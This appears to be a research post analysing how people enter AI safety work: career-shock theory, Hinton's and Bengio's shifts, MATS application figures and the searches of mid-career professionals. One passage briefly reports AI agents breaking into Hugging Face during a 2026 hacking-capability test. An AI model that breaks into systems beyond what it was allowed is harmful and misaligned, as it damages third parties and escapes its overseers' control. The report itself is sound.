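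Other respondents thought that different harms mattered more, including fake news, growing inequality and companies' unethical use of AI. An academic with these priorities might reasonably choose AI ethics over research on losing control of AI.

Sarah Erfani, a professor at the University of Melbourne, takes the danger seriously without expecting it soon. She spoke on a panel with Russell in February 2026 and told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", but that researchers had to work on AI's vulnerabilities now or it would be too late (*AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026).

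Unlike the two men who shared his Turing Award, LeCun did not turn to AI safety. He does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, and in March 2026 he raised $1.03 billion for a company that aims to build AI better able to deal with the physical world (Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). That is roughly thirty times what LawZero had raised by April, although LeCun's backers are investors seeking a profit and Bengio's are mostly donors. LeCun knows as much about neural networks as Bengio does, so a difference in expertise cannot explain why only Bengio switched.

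## Career switches after sudden advances in AI

ChatGPT changed Bengio's research but not LeCun's. Career researchers use the term "career shock" in studying events that redirect some people and not others. *Tales of the unexpected* (Akkermans, Seibert and Mol, 2018) defines a career shock as a disruptive and unusual event that is at least partly outside a person's control and makes them think deliberately about their career. Examples include losing a job and getting an unexpected promotion.

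They wanted to correct a bias in their own field, career research, which since the 1990s had concentrated on how people plan and manage their working lives and had mostly neglected luck. The staged funnel has a similar gap, because it describes how a newcomer gets from one programme to the next but not why they started looking when they did.

### Capability shocks as career shocks

Akkermans and colleagues list several attributes that may change a shock's effect. Most apply easily to a capability shock such as the release of ChatGPT.

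| Attribute | Meaning | The release of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often such events happen | Rare in 2022, though big advances now come more often |
| Predictability | Whether the person could see it coming | Low for most AI researchers |
| Controllability | Whether the person can influence the event or its effects | No say over the release, some choice over how to respond |
| Valence | Whether the experience feels good or bad | Often both at once |
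| Duration | How long the event and its effects last | One day for the release, months or years for the effects |
| Source | Where the shock comes from | One company, but anyone online could try the product |

Frequent advances in AI could make career switches either less or more likely. People get used to events that happen often and may stop reconsidering their careers each time. But Akkermans and colleagues also suggest that repeated shocks might add up until they pass a threshold. They cite research in which employees seemed to ignore broken promises at work up to a point and then react. Bengio's account fits the threshold idea better, since he changed his plans only after ChatGPT had been out for months and GPT-4 had arrived.

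Valence depends on how the event feels, regardless of how it later affects the person's career. Akkermans and colleagues would call having twins a positive shock if it delighted the parent, even if it held back their career. A new AI model can be harder to classify, because a researcher may be both thrilled and frightened that their field's methods work.

One weakness of the definition is that an event counts as a career shock only if it makes someone reconsider their career, so career shocks make people reconsider by definition. The useful questions are how many people reconsidered their careers because of a particular release and how many of them acted on it. People also change jobs without any shock. In a model of resignation that Akkermans and colleagues draw on, a shock comes first in only three of the five ways people decide to leave.

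### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He told MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He had come to believe that AI systems would soon be more intelligent than people.

Geoffrey Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he changed his mind because of PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had assumed that brains were better than the programs he was building to imitate them. He now thought that digital intelligence might be better, and that AI might overtake people in five or 20 years.

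Explaining a joke seems weak evidence on its own, but Hinton gave two further arguments at a conference that week. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton compared the number of connections in a language model with the number in a brain. The model has far fewer, yet he said it knows a thousand times as much as a person. He also pointed out that many copies of a model can run at once and share whatever any of them learns, while a person who has learned quantum mechanics can pass it on only through long and painful teaching.

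Hinton could have made the argument about copies years before PaLM, because engineers could already copy neural networks. PaLM probably led him to take the argument seriously.

He had previously worried only about how people would use AI, for example in autonomous weapons or fake news. He told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity.

Hinton gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving Google. Technical work was getting harder at his age because it requires remembering a lot of fine detail. He wanted to praise Google's past caution, and his praise would sound more credible from outside the company. He had also noticed that he censored himself as an employee, even though nobody told him what to say. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he denied on Twitter that he had left to criticise Google,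 and said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company.

These reasons also help explain why Hinton did not take a safety research job. He was finding technical work difficult, and he told the conference that he had no simple solution to promote. Bengio, by contrast, had a research programme he could turn towards safety. Hinton could instead offer his reputation. When he won a Nobel Prize in 2024, he said it would make people take him more seriously about AI risks, according to the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows* (2024). By then he was calling for regulation and for companies to spend more on safety research, and he had an advisory role at a university institute. He credited Roger Grosse, a safety researcher at Toronto, with convincing him to go public, so a colleague's advice mattered as well as the shock.

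Reports differ on whether Hinton regretted his career. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, citing the New York Times, reports that he partly did. He told Lazarus that he had no real regrets, because the benefits had looked certain and the risks distant when he made his choices. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded for the Nobel Prize, he said he wished he had become concerned sooner. He also guessed that there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within four to 19 years. A year earlier he had said five to 20, so the dates he predicted had not changed despite a year of new models. His views had apparently shifted suddenly once and then stayed stable.

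Hinton is a poor model for most career changers. His job at Google was part-time, he was past the usual retirement age, and he did not need a new employer. A headcount of people paid to work on AI safety might not include him.

### GPT-3 in 2020

There is much less evidence that GPT-3 caused sudden switches. Application numbers for MATS and BlueDot Impact don't cover 2020, because MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22 and BlueDot Impact says it was founded in August 2022. Turner, Wentworth and Byrnes, described above, had all begun moving towards safety by 2019. Hinton and Bengio, who were well placed to judge GPT-3, did not change course when it appeared.

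GPT-3 helped Aaronson move into AI safety work in 2022 by giving him something to test ideas on. An advance in AI can therefore bring people into the field by making research possible, even if it doesn't alarm them.

The September 2025 headcount of the field gives a founding year for each organisation or research group. If Apart Research is counted once, the list has three technical entries founded in 2020, nine in 2021 and 14 in 2022. Nearly all of this growth came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. GPT-3 and new funding may each have contributed, but founding dates alone cannot separate their effects.

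### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Bengio told The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023 that most AI researchers had expected systems as capable as ChatGPT to be perhaps 10 or 20 years away. If any sudden advance in AI led to a wave of applicants for AI safety work, the release of ChatGPT should have.

MATS has the most useful series of application figures. All except the summer 2023 figure are counts of completed applications from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and their dates are inferred from MATS's two rounds a year. The summer 2023 figure comes from Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled site, and may use a different definition.

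| MATS round | Applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

The table has no figure from before ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether 461 was already a surge. One clue is that in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out and while the summer round was still open, MATS wrote that it had "yet to see a massive influx" from its recent advertising on Twitter and on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels. It expected the advertising to bring in weaker applicants on average.

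The big jump came a year later, when summer applications rose to more than two and a half times the earlier figure. ChatGPT could still have caused it, since people who became worried in early 2023 would have needed time to learn enough to apply. However, after a delay that long, many other causes are also possible.

BlueDot changed too much in 2023 for a clean comparison. At the start of the year it did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. By the end it had new websites and a new AI governance course, and it could launch a course every month instead of every four or five months. With that many more places, student numbers could have risen several times over even if public interest had stayed the same.

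Founding dates suggest that ChatGPT had more effect on policy than on technical research. The headcount lists ten technical organisations founded in 2023, fewer than in 2022, and 15 founded in 2024. The number of non-technical organisations founded each year rose from four in 2022 to seven in 2023 and 11 in 2024. This makes sense if technical researchers had been watching language models since GPT-3, while politicians and the public first noticed them with ChatGPT.

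The new organisations include the British and American AI institutes and the European AI Office, all government bodies set up in 2023 or 2024. Together they account for about 135 FTEs on the list, or roughly an eighth of the field. Governments would probably not have set them up so soon without ChatGPT. A civil servant who joined one might say in a survey that a job advert prompted the move, and the survey would then not record ChatGPT's influence.

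### The advances and incidents of 2026

AI companies released stronger models throughout the spring and summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported that about 700 agents took part. The break-in was a capability shock because it showed what the agents could do together, but it was also a security failure, and it probably felt worse to most people than the launch of a product that millions enjoyed.

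MATS's record 2,210 applications were not a response to these events, because that round closed on 18 January 2026, before any of them. Applications for its autumn programme closed on 7 June, according to MATS, too early to show any effect of the July break-in. The published MATS figures therefore don't show how many people applied because of the events of spring and summer.

A recent set of 25 interviews included 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven with people who run organisations or work on recruitment. The professionals said they were concerned about catastrophic risk and wanted to use their experience on something that mattered. Some felt more responsible because they had become parents or worked close to the technology. Motives like these can build up over years without any particular event to prompt them.

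The largest documented move after the 2026 incidents was Anthropic's reassignment of about 150 product engineers. The incidents plausibly caused it, but the company made the decision, so individuals reconsidering their careers does not explain it. Coxon chose to resign from Anthropic in September, but the timing alone does not show that the summer's events were the cause.

### Other explanations for the growth in applications

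Applications to MATS were already rising before 2026 and might have kept rising without any shock. Whether summer 2026 brought an unusual increase depends on which earlier growth rate is used as the baseline. Applications grew 23% from summer 2024 to summer 2025, and another 23% would have meant about 1,790 in summer 2026, roughly 420 fewer than MATS received. But winter applications had just grown by 48%, and at that rate the summer total would have reached about 2,150, close to the actual number of about 2,210.

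Weekly figures would separate growth caused by a shock from steady growth better than annual ones. Growth from a shock should begin suddenly after the event, while steady growth should continue at about the same pace through it. Fellowship applications are badly suited to this test because most people wait for the deadline. Requests to a career adviser can arrive on any day, so 80,000 Hours and similar services could run it better. An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in would also make a better test than a planned launch, because no programme could have timed its advertising to coincide with the incident.

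Applying has also become easier. MATS (2026) shortened its form for the summer round and said most people would finish it in one to two hours. AI writing tools reduce the effort further, and some employers in the field already complain about applications written by chatbots. Better AI could therefore increase the number of applications without making anyone more worried about AI.

More places and better advertising would also increase applications. MATS has moved from two fellowships a year to three and added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations. To distinguish these effects from those of a shock, a programme could ask applicants how they heard about it, as MATS did in 2023. Advertising should mainly increase applications through the channels the programme used, whereas a shock should increase them from every source. Programmes that kept the same form, number of places and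 publicity would provide a comparison.

Layoffs are harder to rule out as an explanation for these switches. Five people in the recent interviews said that public discussion of AI risk was reaching new professions at the same time as cuts in government, charities and large technology companies were leaving experienced people looking for meaningful work. One interviewee from international policy and another from government each knew groups of colleagues who were considering AI safety work.

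A layoff is also a career shock, and it can combine with the shock of an advance in AI. Someone might worry about AI for two years, lose a government job, and only then apply. Asking that person for their main reason would give a misleading answer, because neither the worry nor the layoff was enough alone. It would be better to ask applicants when and why their last job ended, and to compare those who had lost jobs with those who still had one. If layoffs were the main cause, applications to other public-interest fields, such as global health, should have risen at the same time, whereas a capability shock should mostly affect applications to AI safety.

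The difference matters to recruiters because the two groups need different help. Akkermans and colleagues suggest that a negative shock can use up the resources people need to cope with change. A laid-off civil servant has time to retrain but perhaps only a few months' savings, while an engineer alarmed by a new model still has a salary but very little time.

### New concern and old concern

A shock can make someone care about AI risk for the first time, or persuade someone already concerned about it to act. Akkermans and colleagues describe a theory of decision-making that helps distinguish these effects. In this theory, people have mental pictures of what they value, what they want to achieve, and how they plan to achieve it, and they keep to their current plan until something makes them seriously doubt that it will work.

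Hinton's goals changed, because he had not previously thought his work had anything to do with preventing human extinction. Someone who already planned to work on AI safety after ten years in industry needs to change only the plan, since waiting that long is no longer safe if human-level AI seems five years away instead of thirty. Bengio's case is somewhere between these two, because he had known the arguments for years.

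Most of MATS's applicants in 2023 seem to have already been interested in AI safety. In a May 2023 post, MATS said that its fellows generally came from AI safety and effective altruism communities, and illustrated this with 381 answers about how people had heard of the summer programme. But MATS advertised mainly in those communities, which partly explains the answers. Its mentors also usually picked people who already worked in AI, which would exclude most beginners who had only recently become worried about it, however many applied.

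BlueDot's 2022 course began before ChatGPT was released. Most of the participants who newly took up safety work had already been interested in it, and BlueDot thought the course had only sped them up. If sudden advances in AI work the same way, they mostly speed up people whom a book, a friend or a course reached earlier. A funder who evaluates a course after one year would then miss some of its effect, because a student from 2019 might not act on it until 2023.

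A forecast may also prompt a career switch, without a new AI system. Emily Marais, who came from outside AI, moved into AI safety after watching a video about a forecast. Forecasts can make a distant event feel close, as ChatGPT did for Bengio, but they can mislead people if they are badly wrong.

### Whether people who switched suddenly have stayed

Bengio was still working full-time on AI safety and policy three years after he changed direction, and Hinton was still campaigning in late 2024. Both are famous, and neither depends on a fellowship or a short grant. Someone who left a job in early 2023, failed to find safety work and went back would be much less likely to give interviews about it.

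MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni work on AI safety, but does not break that figure down by why they applied. Its 2024 survey covered programmes from before and after ChatGPT, but with about 18 replies per programme, it could show only a very large difference between the two periods. Neither source covers people who never got a place. In the recent interviews, seven of the professionals trying to enter the field said the effort had come to feel unsustainable.

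Later shocks could keep people committed or wear them down. Akkermans and colleagues cite a study in which each new spell of unemployment reduced life satisfaction more than the last, while people were more satisfied with life at a second divorce than at the first. Nobody seems to have established which pattern repeated advances in AI follow. A programme could find out by asking applicants what prompted them to apply and when, then contacting all of them, including those it rejected, two or three years later.

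## Experienced professionals from outside AI

AI safety organisations often say they need people who have run an office, managed a budget or dealt with the press. People with ten to thirty years of that kind of experience have started to apply, and many find it surprisingly hard to get in.

Most of the evidence comes from two rounds of interviews in 2026 and from published accounts by career changers. The two interviewers were funding their own attempts to move into AI safety. They knew which questions to ask, but they acknowledge that they also had a reason to blame the system.

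### Two rounds of interviews

In the first round, they asked employers about "generalists", meaning people who run operations, build organisations or manage research programmes. They contacted about 20 organisations and got seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Nearly all of these came from fieldbuilding and governance groups.

Employers mostly hired generalists through personal contacts. Four participants said so outright, and all but one of the others implied it. The interviewers also noticed that a junior researcher can usually see which programme to try next, whereas a generalist can't. One of them had found only about six programmes for generalists in the field, applied to four and got into one.

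Several employers said they had plenty of keen young applicants but lacked senior people with experience outside the field. They thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks. One organisation had hired such a person to deal with outside institutions and was delighted with the result. But a reader who used to run AI Safety ANZ, a group in Australia and New Zealand, doubted that anyone could learn so fast without a lot of individual mentoring. According to *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025), applicants with the right skills can fail early because they lack "context", or roughly, familiarity with the field.

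But one small research organisation had just filled its operations job through a referral and no longer considered operations hiring a major difficulty.

The second round was the 25 interviews mentioned above, with 18 professionals and seven people on the employers' side. The professionals had 15 years' experience on average, in areas such as law, government, healthcare and technology. Thirteen people called this the most complicated career transition they had made. One went through eight stages in eight months, including a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team.

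Seven interviewees had come to find the effort unsustainable. Three had won transition grants or paid fellowships. Five had started building something of their own, such as a consultancy or a paid service, and three more were considering it. One interviewee worried that this would produce many small, disconnected projects when promising existing ones needed help to grow. The same person also thought trying many things at once might be the best strategy, since nobody knows what will work.

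These counts cannot give a success rate. Most of the 18 came forward because of the first article, which described the way into the field as unreliable, and someone who had found a job in a month had less reason to reply. The interviewers also did not separate people who had already entered the field from those still trying. And "most complicated" is relative to how many career changes a person has made.

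### Four careers

The published accounts describe in more detail what people did during these months. The table shows how long each person had searched before getting a job or, in Marais's case, a first offer of paid work.

| Person | Earlier work | AI safety work | Length of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| An urban planner | 30 years in planning and nonprofits | Operations director at MATS | About a year and a half |
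| A school principal | Ten years running a school in Abu Dhabi | Adviser on AI law and policy at Successif | About 15 months |
| Renn | Over ten years in humanitarian communications | Head of communications strategy at SaferAI | Five to six months |
| Emily Marais | Freelance web design and development | Freelance work | About six months |

The urban planner learned about AI risk from his son. In 2023 he was 57, could have retired within a year and had not applied for a job since 1994. He decided to work on preventing existential risks rather than retire, and kept unusually good records of what followed.

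By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on the attempt. Two-thirds of this went on courses, career coaching, conferences, reading and about 140 conversations, and the rest on job applications and small projects. He did not realise until about April 2024 that he should look for jobs that used his management experience. He had assumed that the subject was too different for much of his past to be relevant.

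In November 2024 he joined an incubator run by Catalyze Impact, which helps people found AI safety organisations. He had wanted a job rather than a startup, but finding one was taking longer than he had hoped. At the incubator, he met researchers from Cadenza Labs, who study how to detect dishonesty in language models, and he spent six months as their unpaid, part-time chief operating officer. He also did paid contract work, including the first operations budget for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had considered him for a permanent job but chosen someone else.

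MATS hired him in June 2025, after about 50 rejections elsewhere. He thought he had always had the skills he offered MATS, and that two years of effort had barely improved them. But he now understood the field's language and organisations, and people in it could vouch for him. Three of his four references came from work he had done during the search, and one came from urban planning.

The school principal left that job in 2022 and then evaluated social programmes in London. From April 2024 they looked for work that would do more good, logging more than 170 actions. They used skills they already had to do unpaid work for new contacts. For example, they drew on their years of managing teachers to coach the director of an AI safety organisation every week, and later joined its advisory board. They also drew on their peace work in Israel and Palestine for a course project on AI governance.

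A personal interest turned out to matter most. In September 2024 the former principal helped host a conference session on difficult conversations with three coaches. One of the coaches later became their career adviser at Successif, a nonprofit that helps mid-career and senior professionals into AI safety work, and referred them for the job there. The former principal already had an offer to manage research at an AI governance think tank, but both sides agreed that the role would not suit the work-life balance the former principal wanted.

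The former principal describes 15 useful steps out of those 170 or more, and warns that hindsight makes the route look more logical than it felt. Someone else could have hosted the same session without meeting anyone who was hiring.

Renn tells her story in 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety*. She had handled communications for the Red Cross and the UN during emergencies including COVID and the war in Ukraine. In early 2025 she spent a few months with friends working in Silicon Valley and came to feel that AI safety might eventually be the only thing that mattered. She had also grown tired of the UN's bureaucracy.

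Her adviser at 80,000 Hours introduced her to people in the field, including the chief of staff at SaferAI, who encouraged her to apply for a vacancy she had missed. She got the job within weeks, before applying to any of the four fellowships she had considered. Contract work for another AI research lab probably helped too. At SaferAI she has the same occupation as before, but in a new subject, explaining research to policymakers, journalists and the public.

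Cameron, in the same article, took about 17 months to move from product management in finance to research management at MATS. They had a new baby and would accept only a stable, permanent job in London, which ruled out most grants and fellowships. Cameron also learned from a project on BlueDot's technical course that they were too rusty for research. They were disappointed, but this led them to apply for jobs that suited them better.

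Both stories come from an article whose publisher offers career advice and invites readers to apply for it at the end. The article's third example, Nathan, needed much less help. He had managed $20 billion of investment funds and was finishing two master's degrees when he filled in a general form on the website of Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire hired him, and he now runs its finances. He says he was very lucky and regrets not acting sooner on what he had believed about AI since 2019.

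### Emily Marais's first offer

Marais had no employer to leave, so she could start small by volunteering for two organisations while keeping her commercial clients (Marais, 2026, *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*). For AISafety.com she interviewed users and led the redesign of the events page. For IAIGA.org she rebuilt the whole website and set up a database to manage signatures. She also took courses, spoke to two career advice services and attended a conference in London.

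The people she met told her the field needed her skills and that she was moving in the right direction. But on 9 June 2026, after six months of treating her paid work "like a side project", she had no contract. She thought few people would persist that long. She had heard rumours that some organisations exploited people willing to work for nothing.

Marais found her first offer of paid work in her email immediately after publishing this. In *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers* (2026), she thinks she would probably still have been waiting if she had wanted a full-time job. An organisation loses little if it pays for a few days of poor work, but it can lose months to a bad permanent hire.

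A grant manager who replied to her thought freelancing worked well for a website or a research memo, where everyone can tell when the job is finished. But a good operations manager is valuable partly because they notice problems nobody has asked them to solve. A freelancer may see the same problems and keep quiet for fear of overstepping. A finance director who already freelanced for charities preferred regular monthly work because it takes time to get to know an organisation.

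In early July Marais was exploring a directory of freelancers for AI safety organisations. She did not say at the time whether the first offer had led to regular work, so her case shows that six months can be enough to get started but not whether it is enough to make a living.

Her experience also raises doubts about the common advice to write in public, which people repeatedly gave her and which had worked for Wentworth and Byrnes. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, replied that he was sceptical too and that applicants should show success at the work they want to be hired for, as a web designer can with a website. He admitted that this is harder in some other jobs, and that a recruiter might do well to write about recruiting.

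All four people brought skills from their old occupations but made their contacts during the search. Aric, by contrast, moved to 80,000 Hours when a former colleague hired him. Career capital seems to transfer unevenly. A planner can use thirty years of management experience in AI safety, but his reputation among planners means little there. That may explain why people with long careers still spend months on activities that look suited to beginners.

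Two of the four, and Cameron, found their first lasting jobs at organisations that train or advise newcomers. These organisations meet many career changers, so it makes sense that they hire some. But their hiring also means that part of the demand for experienced professionals depends on other people continuing to try to enter the field.

### Patterns from Successif's advising

Successif has advised more than 200 mid-career and senior professionals in over 400 sessions. Its advisers have found that rejection is normal, since some jobs attract over a thousand applicants. One successful advisee set monthly targets of five rejected applications and five unanswered messages, so that each failure counted as progress.

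The advisers think contacts matter more than the number of applications. One person had about 100 conversations before finding a suitable job through a referral, although others succeeded after only a few. The former principal recorded putting about 40% of their effort into applications and tests and 20% into building relationships, but the job they took came through a relationship.

Successif also warns against taking too many courses. Studying feels safer than asking strangers for help or sending an application, so people can keep doing it long after it stops being useful. Many of its advisees assume they must become technical experts first, much as the planner assumed his experience would not count. Successif recommends finding out what a particular job requires and learning only that. Some advisees kept the same occupation and moved to an AI safety employer.

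One advisee volunteered for four organisations that had not advertised for volunteers, approaching each with a specific offer of help with leadership and evaluation. This led to a seat on the advisory board of an AI safety organisation. The advisee may be the former principal, whom Successif later hired, as the two descriptions closely match.

Successif has an interest in telling people that persistence and advice pay off, and its article ends by inviting them to apply for its free programme. The article doesn't report how many of Successif's 200 advisees found AI safety jobs or how long it took them. The advice is plausible, and the four careers mostly support it, but Successif's sessions alone can't show how much difference it makes.

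### The financial cost

The planner's search would have been difficult for someone who needed a full salary. He had savings, part-time work and a supportive family, and he had set himself no deadline. Employers paid him about $2,050 for 36 hours of work tests, a reasonable hourly rate, but those hours were only a small part of the time he spent on the search. At least three of the 18 professionals interviewed had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Three others said they could afford the move but knew people who could not.

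Readers of Marais's first post described the same problem. One had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking for an operations job at a charity or similar organisation. Karen Maria Alston, a communications professional making a similar move, said one of her career mentors was leaving the field because she needed an income. Alston asked whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most. Marais replied that some of this selection might be appropriate, because the jobs depend on a small number of donors. That is a fair point about temperament, but a parent with a mortgage may cope well with uncertainty at work and still be unable to go unpaid for a year.

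A transition grant can cover some of the cost, but one person who had successfully changed careers found these grants opaque and hard to apply for from outside. Fellowships also pay, but many require people to move for several months. Marais said she would love to see opportunities that don't require moving.

MacKinlay, in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, treats a mid-career move as a gamble and calculates when it is worth taking. His example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties with enough savings for six months. Searching costs her income and perhaps future prospects. If she succeeds, she gains a job that she values for the good it does, minus any cut in pay. Leaving out some details about timing, the search is worthwhile if:

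applications per year × chance that each one succeeds × total value of the job > cost of a year's search

Suppose a year without work would cost Alice $100,000, the new job is worth $500,000 to her, and she can apply for 20 jobs a year. She breaks even if each application has a 1% chance of success. At that rate, the ten applications she could make in six months would give her about a 10% chance of a job. The attempt could therefore be reasonable by her own standards even though it would probably fail.

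Her real chances are probably worse than this. The calculation treats each application as independent, but an applicant who doesn't suit one operations job is less likely to suit the next. Alice's chances also depend more on how she compares with the other applicants, which she doesn't know, than on anything she can look up.

A job search that is reasonable for Alice may be bad for the field. If the number of jobs is fixed, each extra applicant means, on average, one more failed search. Charities may also lose money, because Alice donates about 10% of her income and might stop while she is out of work. In return, employers get a slightly better choice of candidates. MacKinlay shows that whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much candidates differ. If they are fairly similar, the person hired does the job only a little better than the runner-up would have, and encouraging more people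 to apply soon does more harm than good. If a few candidates are far better than everyone else, finding one of them can be worth hundreds of failed searches.

Nobody has the data to tell which of these is true of AI safety. The data would need to include success rates and some measure of how good the applicants were, including those who failed. Until somebody collects it, advisers can't know whether they are encouraging too many people or too few.

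The planner faced a similar choice. A reader of his first post suggested that he would do more good by staying in his old career and donating part of his income than by searching year after year. He agreed that donating might well achieve more, and sooner, but said he was not ready to be "fully rational or selfless". He was partly burned out and wanted to be personally involved. Those are good reasons to change jobs, though they wouldn't count in a calculation of public benefit.

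### What employers see

One employer received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. Reading them all would take about 56 hours at five minutes each, and one interviewee reported that a CV might get only 30 seconds. Applicants together spend far more time. The interviewers estimated that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for a job, people who don't get it spend 1,996 of the 2,000 hours.

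Some applications are misleading. Recruiters complained of CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and one had spoken to applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. This also hurts honest applicants, because recruiters who have seen many fake CVs have less reason to trust real ones.

Candidates with strong experience did not always perform well. One organisation found candidates with impressive operations CVs "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials. Another candidate, whose background was a less obvious match, did very well by setting sensible priorities, working thoroughly and using independent judgement.

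This is a serious point for applicants who complain that employers undervalue their experience. Someone who has managed a department for a decade may be out of practice at tasks that a five-person charity needs them to do alone. But the report comes from a single organisation, and trials can test the wrong things. One interviewee described a test that covered different skills from those in the job advertisement. The reported result is awkward for employers too, because a quick look at the CVs might have eliminated the person who did so well in the trial.

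Seven of the professionals thought hiring in the field was too cautious, and some had heard employers say they would rather leave a job unfilled than risk a bad hire. Seven interviewees also wanted better feedback. Without it, an applicant can't tell whether they lacked a skill, described it badly or came second to an excellent candidate. Three organisations admitted they had difficulty interpreting credentials from other sectors.

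One hiring manager said that at least 20 people in each round looked qualified to go further. If there is only one job, at least 19 of them will be rejected however fairly the employer chooses. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence about a person's ability, and the planner was right not to read too much into his first 20 rejections.

Employers with so many applicants still report a shortage partly because they are short of particular people. MATS found that research organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise juniors, and an experienced office manager can't fill that gap. A public affairs professional who read Marais's post objected to the claim that AI safety is short of generalists, arguing that people would not have to work unpaid for months to get a job if demand were really so high. The professional thought it would be more honest to ask for "highly skilled generalists".

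West agreed that this was the real need but could not find a good way to advertise for it. "Senior" might discourage talented young people, and "highly skilled" would mostly attract confident people. Asking trusted contacts for names worked better, he said, but meant he never hired anyone from outside his circle. Cathy Bogaart, who has more than 20 years' experience in communications, wondered whether the field has too few organisations to employ everyone who wants to help.

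## Leaving, returning and changing roles

When there are more good applicants than jobs, some people who could do AI safety work end up doing something else. In the staged funnel, they count as lost, but some return years later and some reapply after a rejection. Other people stay in the field and change roles.

### Coming back after years away

One mid-career commenter on an effective altruism forum was worried about AI in 2000, before starting university, but did very little about it for years because they had to earn a living and had more pressing problems. When life became easier, they took up AI safety as a hobby. A couple of years later they had published some work, talked to many people in the field and helped influence the direction of some research.

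The commenter had never had a safety job, so they were returning to an old intention rather than a former job. They did not know whether the hobby would lead to paid work. They had lacked time and energy, and an introductory course would have introduced them to a problem they had known about since their teens.

They thought other mid-career people could do the same, and would bring experience that few others in the field had. But they warned that it might mean taking a less demanding job first. Someone who replied had planned to learn Mandarin in the same way, but after four years had not started because of work.

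Byrnes, the physicist who blogged for a year before he got a grant, defends the hobby route in *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* (2022). He thinks people compromise when they choose paid projects, which have to be both important and immediately fundable, whereas a hobby only has to seem important. His example is solar cells, which he hoped to improve as a graduate student. He co-authored two papers, since cited about 1,400 and 500 times, in laboratories whose projects he says had no chance of producing better or cheaper cells, but researchers at at least two solar cell companies used a program that he had tidied up and published in his free time.

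An absorbing day job can slow AI safety work done as a hobby. Byrnes sometimes worked on laser sensors for self-driving cars, which excited him, and sometimes on military navigation, which did not. He made faster progress on AI safety during the navigation work because he was no longer thinking about sensors in the shower.

A dull job can also leave people too tired to do other work. A software engineer who disliked programming told Byrnes that they had tried to write one short article building on a published paper, but failed because they had little time and no energy. They negotiated a raise, saved money and planned to quit and try research full-time. They thought six months should be enough to find out whether it suited them.

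A reader of Byrnes's draft pointed out that people can spend years on a failing side project because they never try hard enough for the failure to be obvious. Byrnes answered that they should drop it and start something else, but that doesn't much help someone who can't tell whether the project is failing.

Accounts by people who left safety work and came back are harder to find. Rachel, who worked as a web developer before she founded The Curve, is one example. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020) describes a more painful departure. rmoehn, a programmer in southern Japan, had spent four years trying to become a researcher. Paul Christiano funded nine months of this work, but two funds then rejected applications for more money. AI Safety Camp offered rmoehn a place at its 2020 camp in Toronto, but rmoehn could not find the money to live on while taking part.

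In March 2020 rmoehn gave up and decided to look for work that was more fun, such as software development. By October they had returned to coordinate applications for a later AI Safety Camp. The role lasted about four months, until January 2021, and was not the research they had wanted. A survey in summer 2020 would have counted them as having left the field, even though they were helping to run one of its programmes a few months later.

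### Applying again after a rejection

Persistence did not get rmoehn a lasting research job, but repeat applicants to MATS do better than first-time applicants. In the summer 2026 round, 567 applicants, about 26%, said they had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares how many people in each group mentors put on their ranked lists. About two-thirds of ranked applicants received an offer, and the rest went on a waiting list.

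| Applicants | Returning applicants ranked | First-time applicants ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 86 of 567 (15.2%) | 102 of 1,633 (6.2%) |
| Those at the last stage, empirical research | 72 of 278 (25.9%) | 75 of 513 (14.6%) |

MATS attributes most of the difference between returning and first-time applicants to the earlier stages, in which language models screen and score applications. Returning applicants were about 2.4 times as likely as first-timers to end up on a ranked list, but only 1.8 times as likely among those who reached the last stage, where mentors choose.

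However, the figures don't really support "most". About 49% of returning applicants reached the last stage, 1.6 times the rate for first-timers (31%). Their advantage with the mentors was at least as large, and the gap in percentage points grew from 9 to 11.

The counts are also inconsistent. The last-stage row should cover only empirical research, but it contains 791 people, and MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists only 638 empirical applicants at that stage. The 791 may be nearly everyone who reached that stage. If so, counting everyone the mentors ranked, whatever their subject, would make the early stages and the mentors' choices about equally important.

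Returning applicants and first-timers had almost the same average score when they reached the mentors, 2.51 and 2.44 respectively, so mentors were apparently responding to something the score didn't measure. They may have recognised some names from an earlier round.

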